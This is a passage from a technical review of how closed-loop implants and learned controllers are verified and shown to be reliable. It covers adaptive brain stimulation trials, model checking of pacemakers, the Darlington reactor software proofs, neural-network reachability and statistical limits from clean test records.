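These percentages are based on a margin of two hours a day, which is generous and larger than the average benefit. Koeglsperger and colleagues put the average gain at about 1.4 hours, with a standard deviation of 3 hours, and mostly under the dual rule. Good on-time improved for 22 participants and worsened for 13 under the dual rule, while under the single rule it improved for 13 and worsened for 16. The percentages also leave out about a third of the original 68 participants, who did not tolerate adaptive stimulation or whose brain signal was too weak. If everyone who did not reach the dual-rule month counted as a failure, the 91% would fall to a little over half.

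The original success criterion allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation, which the FDA found statistically inadequate during its review. The researchers replaced it with a stricter margin, but because they did so after the trial, the FDA treats the result as descriptive and not as a formal test.

Participants also knew when they had changed from constant to adaptive stimulation, although not which of the two rules they were on. This knowledge may have influenced their strong preference for adaptive stimulation. Of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase, 44 stayed on it. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, about 45% of patients preferred it even though their good on-time was worse. They may have valued something the diary did not record, such as steadier symptoms, or they may have expected the newer therapy to be better. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations.

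In the set-up months, while clinicians were tuning the system, 56% of participants had at least one stimulation-related side effect, compared with 28% in the evaluation months and 5% during the baseline period. The comparison with baseline is biased against adaptive stimulation because clinicians had refined the constant settings long before. Most of the side effects went away after reprogramming, a change of rule or a pause.

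Saving battery power was once a leading argument for adaptive stimulation. Small early studies suggested that it would cut the energy delivered by about 55%. In ADAPT-PD the reduction was between 11% and 15%, depending on the rule and the analysis, and the FDA did not consider it clinically significant. Measuring the brain signal also increases power use by up to about 15%.

The signal is the weakest part of the design. Heartbeats and movement can contaminate the recording and lead the device to raise or lower stimulation for no medical reason. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, had this problem when they programmed the dual rule for eight patients, and had to develop ways to correct it. Overall well-being improved across the group, and six of the eight chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, but these patients also knew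 which mode they were receiving.

Some patients have two stimulators, one for each side of the brain. The FDA warns that one device could detect the other's pulses and respond to them as if they were brain activity. The labelling therefore tells clinicians not to use the adaptive feature in anyone with more than one implanted neurostimulator. Together, the devices could give the wrong therapy even if each followed its rule correctly.

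Patients in Japan have had access to Medtronic's adaptive feature since 2020. Medtronic (2025) announced approval for the European Union and the United Kingdom on 13 January 2025, and the FDA approved the feature on 20 February. Thousands of implanted stimulators already contained the disabled software, so clinics can switch it on without surgery. The FDA concluded that the probable benefits outweigh the risks for carefully selected patients. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it does not show that adaptive stimulation is better than constant stimulation for most people.

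Other signals may work better for some symptoms. Beta activity is a poor indicator of tremor, for example. Koeglsperger and colleagues describe a blinded study in which stimulation controlled by a faster rhythm, about 60 to 90 cycles a second, reduced the time patients spent with their most bothersome symptoms. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports a rule for patients whose feet seem to freeze to the floor as they walk. The rule adjusts stimulation according to how long each burst of beta activity lasts, and it helped about as much as constant stimulation did. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* describes work with five patients who have a Medtronic implant that the FDA allows only in research.

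### Implants as agents, and a learned pacemaker

Every device described so far has been implanted in patients, and each follows a rule whose numbers people set. Researchers in artificial intelligence have been interested in such devices for at least twenty years. The conference paper *Implantable medical devices as agents and part of multiagent systems* (2006) describes implants as a growing population of isolated agents and argues that many of them could work together in multiagent systems. Its experiments explored medical monitoring, not a new way of choosing therapy. The two brain stimulators that wrongly register each other's pulses as brain activity are an example of the problems isolation can cause. If they shared the timing of their pulses, each might be able to discount the other's, although a link between them would add another part that could fail.

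A pacemaker that learned its pacing rule exists only in simulation. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Komp, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained one by reinforcement learning, using examples of good and bad pacing instead of a reward formula. Earlier researchers derived the reward from requirements written in formal logic, but translating a requirement into logic is difficult and easy to get wrong. Komp and colleagues argue that cardiologists would find it easier to mark which recordings look right.

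In the first of two stages, they trained a neural network to tell correct pacing from faulty pacing. An existing pacemaker program, connected to a simulated heart, produced 5,000 recordings of correct pacing, and the researchers made 6,000 faulty ones in which pulses were missing or out of place. The better of two network types scored about 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that both missed errors and false alarms lower.

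In the second stage, this network supplied the agent's reward. At each step the agent could pace the atrium, pace the ventricle or wait, and the network scored that action using the preceding 20 to 100 steps as context. Training ran for 50,000 episodes on a simulated heart with random variations. Komp and colleagues repeated the training eight times, with both types of network and four context lengths.

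They then tested the trained agent on a healthy heart and five heart conditions, for 50,000 steps each, and found no wrong or missing pulses. They report a total of 350,000 steps, or about 2.75 hours of heartbeats, but six tests of that length add up to 300,000 steps, or about 2.4 hours. Either total is far shorter than the years a real pacemaker has to run.

What the agents learned is more convincing than the test. All eight reduced to the same small state diagram, with one permitted action per state, and a pacemaker designer inspected it. An engineer could therefore replace the learned policy with a short written rule and apply the usual methods of proof to it.

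The same result limits what the experiment shows about learning. The good examples came from a program that already implemented the standard rule, so the agent rediscovered a known answer. The states also record which timers are running, so the agent seems to have learned what to do when a timer ends but not how long the timers should be, which is what a clinician adjusts. It also paced the healthy heart's atrium 979 times, presumably because the simulated rate sometimes drifted below the lower limit. Those pulses meet the specification, though a cardiologist might not want them.

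Komp and colleagues also assumed clean signals, with the noise already filtered out. Getting clean signals is much of the difficulty in real implants, as the defibrillator and the brain stimulators show. The researchers say that current reinforcement learning cannot guarantee safe operation in a medical device, and refer to other work on formal checks and on "shields" that block unsafe actions. They present learning as a way to build pacemakers that adapt to each patient, but the agent they tested had finished training and did not adapt.

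Machine learning may reach patients sooner if it only sets the numbers in a written rule. Beta activity drifts with medication and as the disease progresses, so clinicians must periodically review the thresholds of adaptive brain stimulators. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* proposes a learned model that would forecast this drift over months, as a step towards stimulators that tune themselves. The study used recordings from four patients with implants. Three preferred adaptive stimulation, and the fourth returned to constant stimulation because it controlled tremor better. Such a model would leave the threshold rule in place and could work within the clinician's limits on stimulation strength. But it would set thresholds that clinicians now set at follow-up visits, and a poor forecast could leave a patient with too much or too little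 stimulation for weeks without any single adjustment looking wrong.

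## Correctness: what can be proved about an agent

An agent is correct if it does what its specification requires, and safe if it is acceptably unlikely to cause harm. One does not guarantee the other. A reactor trip that acts at 99% of the specified pressure is incorrect but unlikely to hurt anyone. A pacemaker that follows its timers during a fast atrial rhythm, and so doubles the ventricular rate, is correct but may harm the patient.

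Engineers can sometimes prove that a program is correct, which testing alone cannot do. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Asmis draws on his experience as a Canadian nuclear regulator to compare software with the building around a reactor. A building that withstands 1.15 times its design pressure should withstand every lower pressure too. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can pass two tests with nearly identical inputs and fail on an input between them.

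### Model checking a pacemaker

In model checking, a program explores every state that a model of the system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. Jiang and colleagues model-checked their two-lead pacemaker with UPPAAL, a tool that works on timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with clocks attached. A transition can require a clock to have reached some value and can reset a clock to zero.

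The pacemaker model has five automata, one for each of the main timers described in the previous section. Two more represent the heart, one for the atria and one for the ventricles. Each of these two produces a beat at any moment between a minimum and a maximum time after the last one. If the minimum is zero and the maximum is infinite, the model can produce every possible sequence of beats, including many that no real heart would produce.

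A clock can take infinitely many values, but the pacemaker only compares its clocks with a few whole numbers. Clocks at 850.2 ms and 850.7 ms pass and fail the same comparisons, so a model checker can treat them as one case. With several clocks, the checker also has to track which will reach its next whole number first, but the number of cases, though large, is still finite.

The first property is the lower rate limit. In words, no more than 1,000 ms ever pass between one ventricular beat and the next. In UPPAAL's logic it reads:

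A[] (Pvv.two_a imply Pvv.t ≤ TLRI)

Pvv is a monitor, an extra automaton that observes the beats without affecting them. Its clock t restarts at each ventricular beat, and it enters the state two_a when the next ventricular beat arrives. TLRI is the 1,000 ms limit. The letter A means "in every possible run", and the brackets mean "at every moment".

A second property requires at least 400 ms between any ventricular beat and the pacemaker's next ventricular pulse. The basic pacemaker satisfies both properties. The result holds for one set of timer values, which Jiang and colleagues took from normal clinical use. They say that checking every combination a clinic could program is infeasible.

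### A fast rhythm that the pacemaker sustains

A pacemaker can satisfy both limits and still keep the heart beating far too fast. In endless loop tachycardia, an early ventricular beat travels backwards through the heart and triggers the atria. The pacemaker senses this atrial beat and paces the ventricle 150 ms later. That pulse also travels backwards, and the cycle repeats. If the backward trip takes 250 ms, each cycle lasts 400 ms and the heart beats 150 times a minute, the fastest rate the pacemaker may impose.

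The pacemaker responds as specified to what it senses at every step, so a test that feeds it recorded signals will miss the problem. The loop exists only when the pacemaker's pulses affect the heart.

To find the loop, Jiang and colleagues used UPPAAL to check whether the pattern continues forever at the upper rate limit in at least one run. They first restricted the model heart so that neither chamber would beat that fast by itself. UPPAAL found no such run because a ventricular pulse could not trigger the model's atria, which followed only their own timer. The loop appeared once the researchers added a path that carried signals in both directions.

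Boston Scientific's remedy detects ventricular pulses at the upper rate limit that are each followed by an atrial beat after a nearly constant delay. If the delay stays within 32 ms of its first value for 16 consecutive cycles (about six and a half seconds at 150 beats a minute), the pacemaker lengthens its atrial refractory period once, to 500 ms. The next backward signal falls inside that period and triggers no pulse, so the loop ends. When Jiang and colleagues added a version of this rule, UPPAAL no longer found an endless loop, and both rate limits still held.

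The same check found two faults in mode switching, the rule that stops the pacemaker from following fast atria. When the device switches back to normal operation, the next ventricular pulse can be up to 150 ms late. The gap between beats can then reach 1,150 ms, which violates the lower rate limit.

The second fault can prevent the switch altogether. For 50 ms after each ventricular beat, the pacemaker ignores atrial signals completely. If the atria beat every 180 ms and one beat falls in that window, the pacemaker measures a single interval of 360 ms. That exceeds the 350 ms threshold, so the device counts the interval as slow and lowers the counter that should trigger the switch. If this happens often enough, the counter never reaches eight.

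One late beat would harm few patients. The model follows a published description, so the manufacturer's code may not have either fault. The result still shows that a new feature can invalidate an earlier proof, so engineers have to repeat the check after each addition.

### What probabilities add

A yes-or-no answer is of little use for some questions. "The heart always beats between 60 and 100 times a minute" is false without a pacemaker and still false with one, because a pacemaker cannot slow a fast heart. In *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers*, Chen, Diciolla and colleagues instead asked how likely a good rhythm is.

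They kept the pacemaker model of Jiang and colleagues but replaced the heart model with one that generates realistic electrical signals. At fixed intervals, the new model picks a normal, slow or fast rhythm at random. The probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the first rhythm, and 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for each later one. The program runs through every possible sequence of rhythms, checks the heart rate in each and adds up the probabilities of the sequences that pass.

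| Periods | Good rhythm without the pacemaker | Good rhythm with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.324 | 0.632 |
| 6 | 0.236 | 0.542 |
| 9 | 0.172 | 0.464 |

Two formulas reproduce these figures. Without the pacemaker, the heart must be normal in all n periods, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9^(n−1). With it, slow periods also count as good and only fast ones fail, so the probability is 0.7 × 0.95^(n−1). The check therefore established that the pacemaker corrects the slow rhythm and does not change the others. Everything else in the table comes from the switching probabilities, which the researchers chose for illustration. They suggest estimating these probabilities from a patient's own data, and the answer would then be as accurate as that estimate.

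The method also gives expected values, such as energy use. Chen and colleagues counted one unit of energy for each pulse, multiplied the number of pulses in each sequence by the sequence's probability, and added the results. The total was 25.6 units over three periods and 39.9 over nine. A manufacturer could estimate battery life this way by using the actual energy of each pulse.

The computing time grows quickly with the number of periods. With three possible rhythms in each of nine periods, there are 19,683 sequences, and checking them took nearly 17 hours on an ordinary computer of the time.

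### The Darlington shutdown systems

A pacemaker's timers fit in a small model, but engineers in Canada attempted a similar proof on the full code of a reactor's protection system. In the late 1980s, Ontario Hydro's Darlington station was nearly ready to start, with two separate shutdown systems that relied on software to determine when to trip the reactor. One system had 7,000 lines of Fortran and the other had 13,000 lines of Pascal, according to *Parnas Tables*, an account by Kelly, an engineer who worked on the verification.

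The utility had already tested the software extensively, but the regulator had no agreed way to judge it and turned to the computer scientist David Parnas. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the procedure he proposed:

1. Engineers wrote down the required behaviour as tables of conditions and results, using the existing documents and their knowledge of the reactor.
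2. A team of analysts worked through the code and wrote a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated whether each mathematical difference changed the behaviour.
4. The utility and the reactor's designer presented the results to the regulator in a guided walkthrough.

One such table from the later redesign covers a special trip limit for abnormal conditions. Operators can request the limit with an ON button and cancel it with an OFF button.

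| ON button | OFF button | Special limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

*Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (Wassyng and Lawford, 2003) gives two rules for every table used to specify software: the conditions must cover every case, and no two may hold at once. A programmer could easily forget the case in which someone presses two buttons at once, but the omission is hard to overlook in a table because a row is missing.

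The overall comparison has a compact form. Let M be the physical quantities that the system monitors, such as neutron levels, and C the quantities it controls, such as the trip signal. The requirements define a function REQ from M to C. In the real system, input hardware (IN) turns M into numbers, the software (SOF) computes other numbers from them, and output hardware (OUT) turns those into C. The engineers have to show that, for every M and every relevant past value,

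OUT(SOF(IN(M))) = REQ(M)

within stated tolerances. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, call this the four-variable model, after M, C and the software's own inputs and outputs.

The analysts did nearly all of this by hand. Kelly recalls that he and many colleagues worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. One subroutine with 34 executable lines produced about 21 pages of tables, and the full set filled 24 thick binders. Kelly puts the cost at $18 million in one place and "upwards of" $30 million in another. He estimates that interest on the finished plant came to about $1.8 million a day, so a delay of more than ten days would have cost more than the lower figure.

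Asmis writes that the analysts compared the entire program text of both systems with the requirements, while Kelly complains that the process ignored "real issues" such as the compiler, timing and the kernel (the core software that runs the program). Both accounts can be right, because the proof covered what the programmers wrote but not everything the computer needed to run it.

Kelly also says that the money bought no increase in safety. A slide from the University of Limerick (2005), where Parnas's research group was based, suggests otherwise. It reports that inspection at a nuclear plant found 218 discrepancies after six years of careful testing, and that only one error came to light in the next 15 years of use. The slide does not name the plant, though the dates fit Darlington. A discrepancy need not be dangerous, and Kelly's slides quote two claims, one of a coding error that affected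 safety and one of a coding error that did not. The inspection found discrepancies that testing had missed, but these accounts do not establish how many could have prevented a trip.

The regulator licensed the plant in 1990 but allowed no changes to the software, because any change might have meant repeating the whole exercise. It also told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software so that engineers could maintain it. The redesign team wrote the tables first and then wrote the code from them. This made the final comparison of code with design "remarkably straightforward", according to Wassyng and Lawford. A theorem prover called PVS checked part of the design automatically. Wassyng and Lawford say their methods remained weakest on timing.

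### Why learned policies are harder

The Darlington analysts could compare code with requirements because both described the same decisions in similar terms. A neural network is as precise as a program and also has an exact table, but the table is too large for anyone to read. In the most common design, each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. Each pattern of zero and non-zero units is one row of the table, with its own simple formula. Daeil Lee's emergency agent has 128 hidden units. If they are of this kind, its table could have up to 2^128 rows, or about 3 × 10^38. Even without the many patterns that can never occur, the table would be far too long to read.

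Testing every combination of inputs is no better. Ten values for each of that agent's 17 inputs would make 10^17 combinations, which would take more than 3,000 years to test at a million per second. Even then, as Asmis warns, the values between those tested would remain unchecked.

Reachability analysis avoids testing single points by following a whole range of inputs through the network at once. As an illustration, let x be the gap between actual and demanded reactor power, in percentage points, and suppose the gap must stay within 2.2 points either way. A tiny network with two hidden units computes a correction u:

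h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

u = −0.5 × h₁ + 0.5 × h₂

In the plant model, the next gap is x′ = x + u. If x lies between −1 and 2, then h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 0.5. Adding the ranges of x and u gives a range of −2 to 2.5 for x′, which exceeds the limit.

This does not mean that the controller can break the limit. The calculation paired the largest x with the largest u, although a large x always produces a negative u. Splitting the range removes most of this error:

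- For x from −1 to 0, h₁ is 0 and u lies between 0 and 0.5, so x′ lies between −1 and 0.5.
- For x from 0 to 2, h₂ is 0 and u lies between −1 and 0, so x′ lies between −1 and 2.

In both cases x′ stays between −1 and 2, the range the calculation started from. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the gap never leaves that range. This proves the result for infinitely many starting points without simulation.

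Larger problems are harder because the excess width in the ranges builds up from step to step, and each split adds more cases. The start-up agent of Bae, Kim and Lee makes up to 360 decisions in a run, and the physics of its plant is much more complex than a single addition. Its two operating limits would be natural properties to check. The agent was still breaking them late in training, so an analysis of that version should produce counterexamples instead of a proof. The designers could then add these counterexamples to the training.

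Engineers can sometimes get around the problem by reducing a learned policy to something small, as Komp and colleagues did with their simulated pacemaker, and checking the result with ordinary tools. They can also leave the policy unproved and prove that a simpler program blocks its unsafe commands during operation.

### From "proved" to "safe"

Suppose that engineers have a valid proof. To conclude that the system is safe, they need four more premises:

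1. The model of the plant or body is faithful to the real one.
2. The specification is complete, so it rules out every behaviour that could do serious harm.
3. The code matches the model that the engineers proved.
4. The hardware behaves as the code assumes.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. Cases from pacemakers and Darlington show how each premise can be false.

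The first heart model that Jiang and colleagues used was not faithful, and a team that relied on it alone would have wrongly concluded that the pacemaker could not sustain an endless loop. A common remedy is to make the model more permissive than reality, since any property that holds for a heart that can beat at any moment also holds for a real one. This works for the two rate limits but not for the loop, because the permissive model also allows naturally fast atria, and the model checker cannot then determine whether the pacemaker is the cause. Chen and colleagues similarly object that the random heart model allows extremely irregular rhythms that interfere with checking some properties.

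Engineers could prove that a learned reactor agent is safe on the simulator it was trained on, but the agent could still fail in the plant if it had learned to exploit one of the simulator's errors.

It is harder to show that a specification is complete. The pacemaker stayed within its two rate limits throughout the endless loop, so it would have met a specification that contained only those limits. At Darlington, the reasons for some design decisions had been lost by the time of the redesign, and Wassyng and Lawford report that in at least one case the team included a requirement that later turned out to be a problem. People also misread the requirements despite the mathematical notation. The requirements set no explicit timing tolerance for certain internal calculations, and one group concluded that any delay was acceptable while another concluded that none was. The resulting design differed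 significantly from what the verifiers expected.

Each time someone discovers a new hazard, engineers can add a property to the specification and run the check again, which costs much less than a new clinical trial. But they can only add properties for hazards they know about. Cardiologists already knew about endless loop tachycardia when Jiang and colleagues looked for it. The list of known hazards is likely to be much less complete for an agent in a reactor emergency, where combinations of faults are numerous and mostly untried.

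A model can differ from the code in small ways that are easy to miss. UPPAAL cannot store past clock readings, so Jiang and colleagues could not model Boston Scientific's loop detector exactly. Their version compares each delay with a fixed range and acts after eight cycles instead of 16. The proof applies only to that version, so the manufacturer's could still contain an error. Darlington's analysts narrowed this gap by starting from the code, but Wassyng and colleagues note that a proof about source code still depends on the compiler preserving the code's meaning.

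One remedy is to generate the code automatically from the model, which Jiang and colleagues say is possible for their pacemaker. Engineers must then trust the translator instead of the programmer, but they can reuse and re-examine one translator across many projects. They can analyse a neural network's installed weights directly, although an analysis in exact arithmetic may give slightly different results from a device that rounds its numbers.

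A hardware fault can make a proof's conclusion false even when every other premise holds. For example, if a pacemaker's wire deteriorates, noise can hide some of the heart's beats. The timers then run out even though the heart has just beaten, and the device adds pulses that the patient does not need. Chen and colleagues modelled this by adding random noise to the sensed signal. When the pacemaker missed half the beats of a healthy heart, it was likely to cause a fast rhythm, even though its software followed every rule.

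Engineers can respond by including such faults in the model, as Chen and colleagues did, or by designing the system to tolerate them. The redesigned Darlington software treats a stuck button as a request for the special trip limit, presumably because that is the more cautious setting. Each shutdown system also has three separate trip computers, which helps when one of them breaks but not when the program contains a mistake, because, as Asmis points out, copies of the same software will all make the same error.

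## Reliability: what tests and trials can show

Engineers rarely have a proof for a sizable learned policy. More often, they have a record of runs in which nothing went wrong, which is evidence of reliability. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failing, in a stated use, over a stated period or number of demands. Engineers usually give the probability of failure on demand for a safeguard that acts only when needed, and failures per hour or per year for a controller that runs continuously.

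A controller with a smaller average error can still be less reliable. Suppose one controller always finishes 1% away from the demanded power, while another is normally within 0.1% but overshoots by 50% once in a thousand runs. The second has the smaller average error, about 0.15%, but it is the only one that ever fails if an overshoot of more than 10% counts as a failure.

Software can have a probability of failure even though it always does the same thing given the same inputs and internal state. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli attributed the randomness to the software's surroundings. A plant or a body feeds the program an unpredictable sequence of inputs, and some sequences expose a flaw. A reliability figure therefore describes the software in a particular use, and it can change with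 that use even if the software stays the same.

### What a clean record supports

If a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. With few tests, the exact form is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The language model agent of Han, Yu and Kim passed all ten runs of each scenario, so at 95% confidence its failure probability in each scenario could be as high as 26%. Lee and Kim demonstrated a single complete run of their start-up controller, which gives an upper limit of 95%.

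A system worse than this limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that this particular system is better than the limit also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

- **2,000 clean simulator runs** support a limit of 0.15%, or about one failure in 670. None of the 2,000 test runs of the best language model controller missed the target power by more than 10%, so the limit applies to misses of that size in that simulator.
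- **A claim of 1 in 10,000 per demand** needs about 30,000 clean runs, or 46,000 for 99% confidence. If one run fails, the 95% requirement rises to about 47,000.
- **An implant that judges 100,000 heartbeats a day** with an error rate of one in a million makes an error about once in ten days. Showing that its error rate is no higher than this would take 3 million clean heartbeats. Showing that it makes no more than one error in ten years would take about 1.1 billion.

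An error on one heartbeat may not matter, because a pacemaker checks the next beat about a second later, and a defibrillator that requires 30 fast intervals out of 40 can tolerate a few misread ones. For a defibrillator, errors per treatment decision are a more useful measure than errors per heartbeat, but treatment decisions are far rarer, so data on them take longer to collect.

### Butler and Finelli's argument and the replies

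Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years to see one fail.

They then examined two ways around this. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

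A second approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But testers cannot confirm that the failures are independent. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

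The arithmetic seems sound, but it concerns failure rates below about one in 10 million per hour. Nuclear protection systems usually have more modest targets. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) give the targets for Sizewell B in England as 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based primary system and 1 in 10,000 for a hardwired secondary one. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concludes that the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) takes a similar position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing for putting numbers on software reliability but claiming only that this is possible in at least one meaningful case and probably impractical in others.

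Butler and Finelli accept that testing faster than real time works for systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, checking their one-in-a-billion target takes over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They warn that slower systems usually need longer for each input, and that someone must also decide whether each answer was right. For an emergency agent, 30,000 cooldowns of at least 98 minutes each add up to at least 5.6 years of plant time. Ten simulators running at twice real time, the setup Kim and Kim used, would finish in about 100 days.

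Assessors can also count evidence other than tests. In a Bayesian assessment, they assign probabilities to possible failure rates before testing, based on evidence such as design quality or a proof, and revise them as results arrive. Few assessors could justify a complete set of these initial probabilities, known as a prior. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only a few of them, and uses the prior consistent with those few that gives the most pessimistic result.

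Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how much testing this caution adds. In their example, an assessor wants a 99% probability that software will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts from a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor commits to only three probabilities from that prior, the number rises to 46,861. If one demand fails, the required totals are 9,229 and 52,320.

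The method gives more favourable results when the assessor starts with strong grounds for confidence. Suppose a proof leaves an assessor 90% sure that the software can never fail, but with no view on how often it fails if it can. After a long run without failures, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a worst-case probability of about 97% that the software will handle the same number of further demands without failing. A single failure reduces this worst-case probability to zero, because the software is then certainly faulty and the assessor has no view on how often faulty software fails. For a learned policy that nobody can read, it is hard to see what would justify the initial 90%. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the starting beliefs strongly influence the result for very low failure rates, so much of the case for reliability depends on justifying those beliefs.

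The third reply is to claim lower reliability. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), treats a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand as the best justifiable claim for any single computer-based safety system. For the two lower safety classes, the limits are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Without a robust justification, inspectors should accept no claim better than about 3 in 10. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, but gives more weight to how well engineers built the software and to independent checks of the result.

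These limits are unlikely to be looser for learned software. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) applies its existing positions to machine learning, and describes a software reliability level as "less demonstrable than other requirements". A designer could claim that an agent fails no more than once in ten demands, which 29 tests without a failure would support, and rely on separate equipment for the remaining reliability. This seems the most practical approach for learned agents, provided that the separate equipment is independent. ONR also warns against adding up the credit for several low-integrity systems that help in the same accident. Together, they should be credited with a failure probability no lower than about 1 in 10.

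### From the simulator to the plant or patient

The 3/n limit applies to the simulator, and extending it to the real system takes a further step:

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + d

Here d is the probability that a run would pass in the simulator but fail in reality. More simulated runs reduce only the first term. If d is 1%, 30,000 clean runs support a limit of about 1%, not 0.01%. Engineers can estimate d by repeating simulated runs on real equipment, but the 3/n limit applies there too. To show that d is below 1%, they would need about 300 matched runs without a disagreement, which is hardly feasible for reactor accidents.

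A reactor core changes as its fuel burns, so one simulator setting cannot represent it for long. Operators gradually reduce the boron in the coolant between refuellings. Warmer coolant tends to lower the power, but it also contains less boron per litre, which partly offsets the fall. Late in the fuel's life there is little boron left, so the same change in temperature changes the power more. A policy trained only on a fresh core could then overcorrect. Training on cores of several ages would help, as long as the simulator models each one well.

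Sensor drift can hide a failure. If a power reading drifts 2% low, a policy that holds the reading at 100% is running the reactor at 102%. Tests with perfect sensors would never reveal this, and the plant's records would look correct. Lee and Kim tested their controller with a signal that periodically stuck, but a slow drift may be harder to handle because each reading remains plausible.

Patients vary more than reactors of one design. Jiang and Mangharam (2015), in *High-Confidence Medical Device Software Development*, write that people differ from one another by orders of magnitude more than two cars from the same assembly line. An implant also has few sensors, so its readings may not distinguish two conditions that need different treatment. Jiang and Mangharam validated their simulated heart on a variety of common rhythm disorders, so a device could pass every test on it and still mistreat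 a patient with a rare disorder.

Even an accurate simulator gives the wrong failure probability if the test scenarios don't occur in the same proportions as in real use. Suppose a controller never fails with healthy sensors but fails one time in ten with a drifting one. If sensors drift on 1% of real demands, its failure probability is 0.1%. Testers who include drift in only one run in a thousand will estimate 0.01%, and those who leave it out will estimate zero. Testers can run hard cases more often than they occur and reweight the results, but they must have thought of those cases and know how common they are. Jiang and Mangharam mark two mechanisms that a sample hazard analysis missed when considering how a pacemaker could drive the heart too fast.

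Repeated runs may also add less evidence than their number suggests. If a simulator gives the same result every time it starts from the same conditions, running 300 scenarios 100 times each produces 30,000 runs without failure but supports a limit of only 1% on the failure probability, p. Salako and Zhao model this problem with one extra number, λ, the probability that one failure directly follows another. When λ equals p, the tests are independent. When λ is 1, every test repeats the first result, so the chance of seeing no failures is 1 − p regardless of the number of tests. Software that fails once in 10,000 demands would then have a 99.99% chance of passing a million tests.

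Salako and Zhao then gave an assessor a 5% suspicion that the tests were correlated in this way. The assessor's worst-case confidence in a target of 1 in 10,000 rose with the first clean tests, peaked and eventually fell towards zero. If the software has any chance of failing, a long enough series of independent tests should produce a failure. As a clean record grows, it therefore becomes more likely that the tests are too easy or that the check for failure is broken. This decline depends on assuming that the software cannot be perfect, and preliminary results without that assumption are much closer to the standard ones. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that in some scenarios a clean record gives less confidence than one with a few failures.

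The definition of failure can change the result as much as the number of runs can. Lee and colleagues' language model controller had no failures in 2,000 runs at the 10% tolerance, but 160 at 1%. Only the final power counted, so a run that overshot badly and then settled at the target would have passed. A criterion for a real plant would have to cover the whole run, including temperatures and pressures.

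### What clinical trials add

A clinical trial tests the device in patients with real sensors, so it avoids the gap between simulator and reality, but it usually has far fewer independent cases than simulation. Trials of a few hundred patients can measure an average benefit, as the main trials of responsive and closed-loop stimulators did, but can easily miss a rare device error. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one such error.

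| Share of patients affected | Trial of 300 patients | Follow-up of 30,000 patients | Expected cases among 3 million patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost certain | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | Almost certain | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 95% | 300 |

Jiang and Mangharam estimate that three million people worldwide have pacemakers. An error that a trial would probably miss could therefore affect hundreds or thousands of them.

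The limit that an error-free trial puts on the error rate depends on whether heartbeats or patients are counted as tests. A three-month trial of 130 cardiac patients covers more than a billion heartbeats, and if none went wrong, the limit would be about 2.5 errors per billion beats. Counting heartbeats is reasonable for an error that random electrical noise could cause in anyone. If the error arises only in people with an unusual heart rhythm, however, each patient is closer to a single test, and the limit is 3/130, or 2.3% of patients. The trial cannot show which limit applies to an error that nobody has yet seen.

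Doctors may also see a failure without recognising it. If a defibrillator fails to treat a fatal rhythm, they may attribute the death to the heart disease that led them to implant the device. Many implants record the signals around each treatment, so a clinic can check whether a shock was justified, but a missed treatment may leave no such recording.

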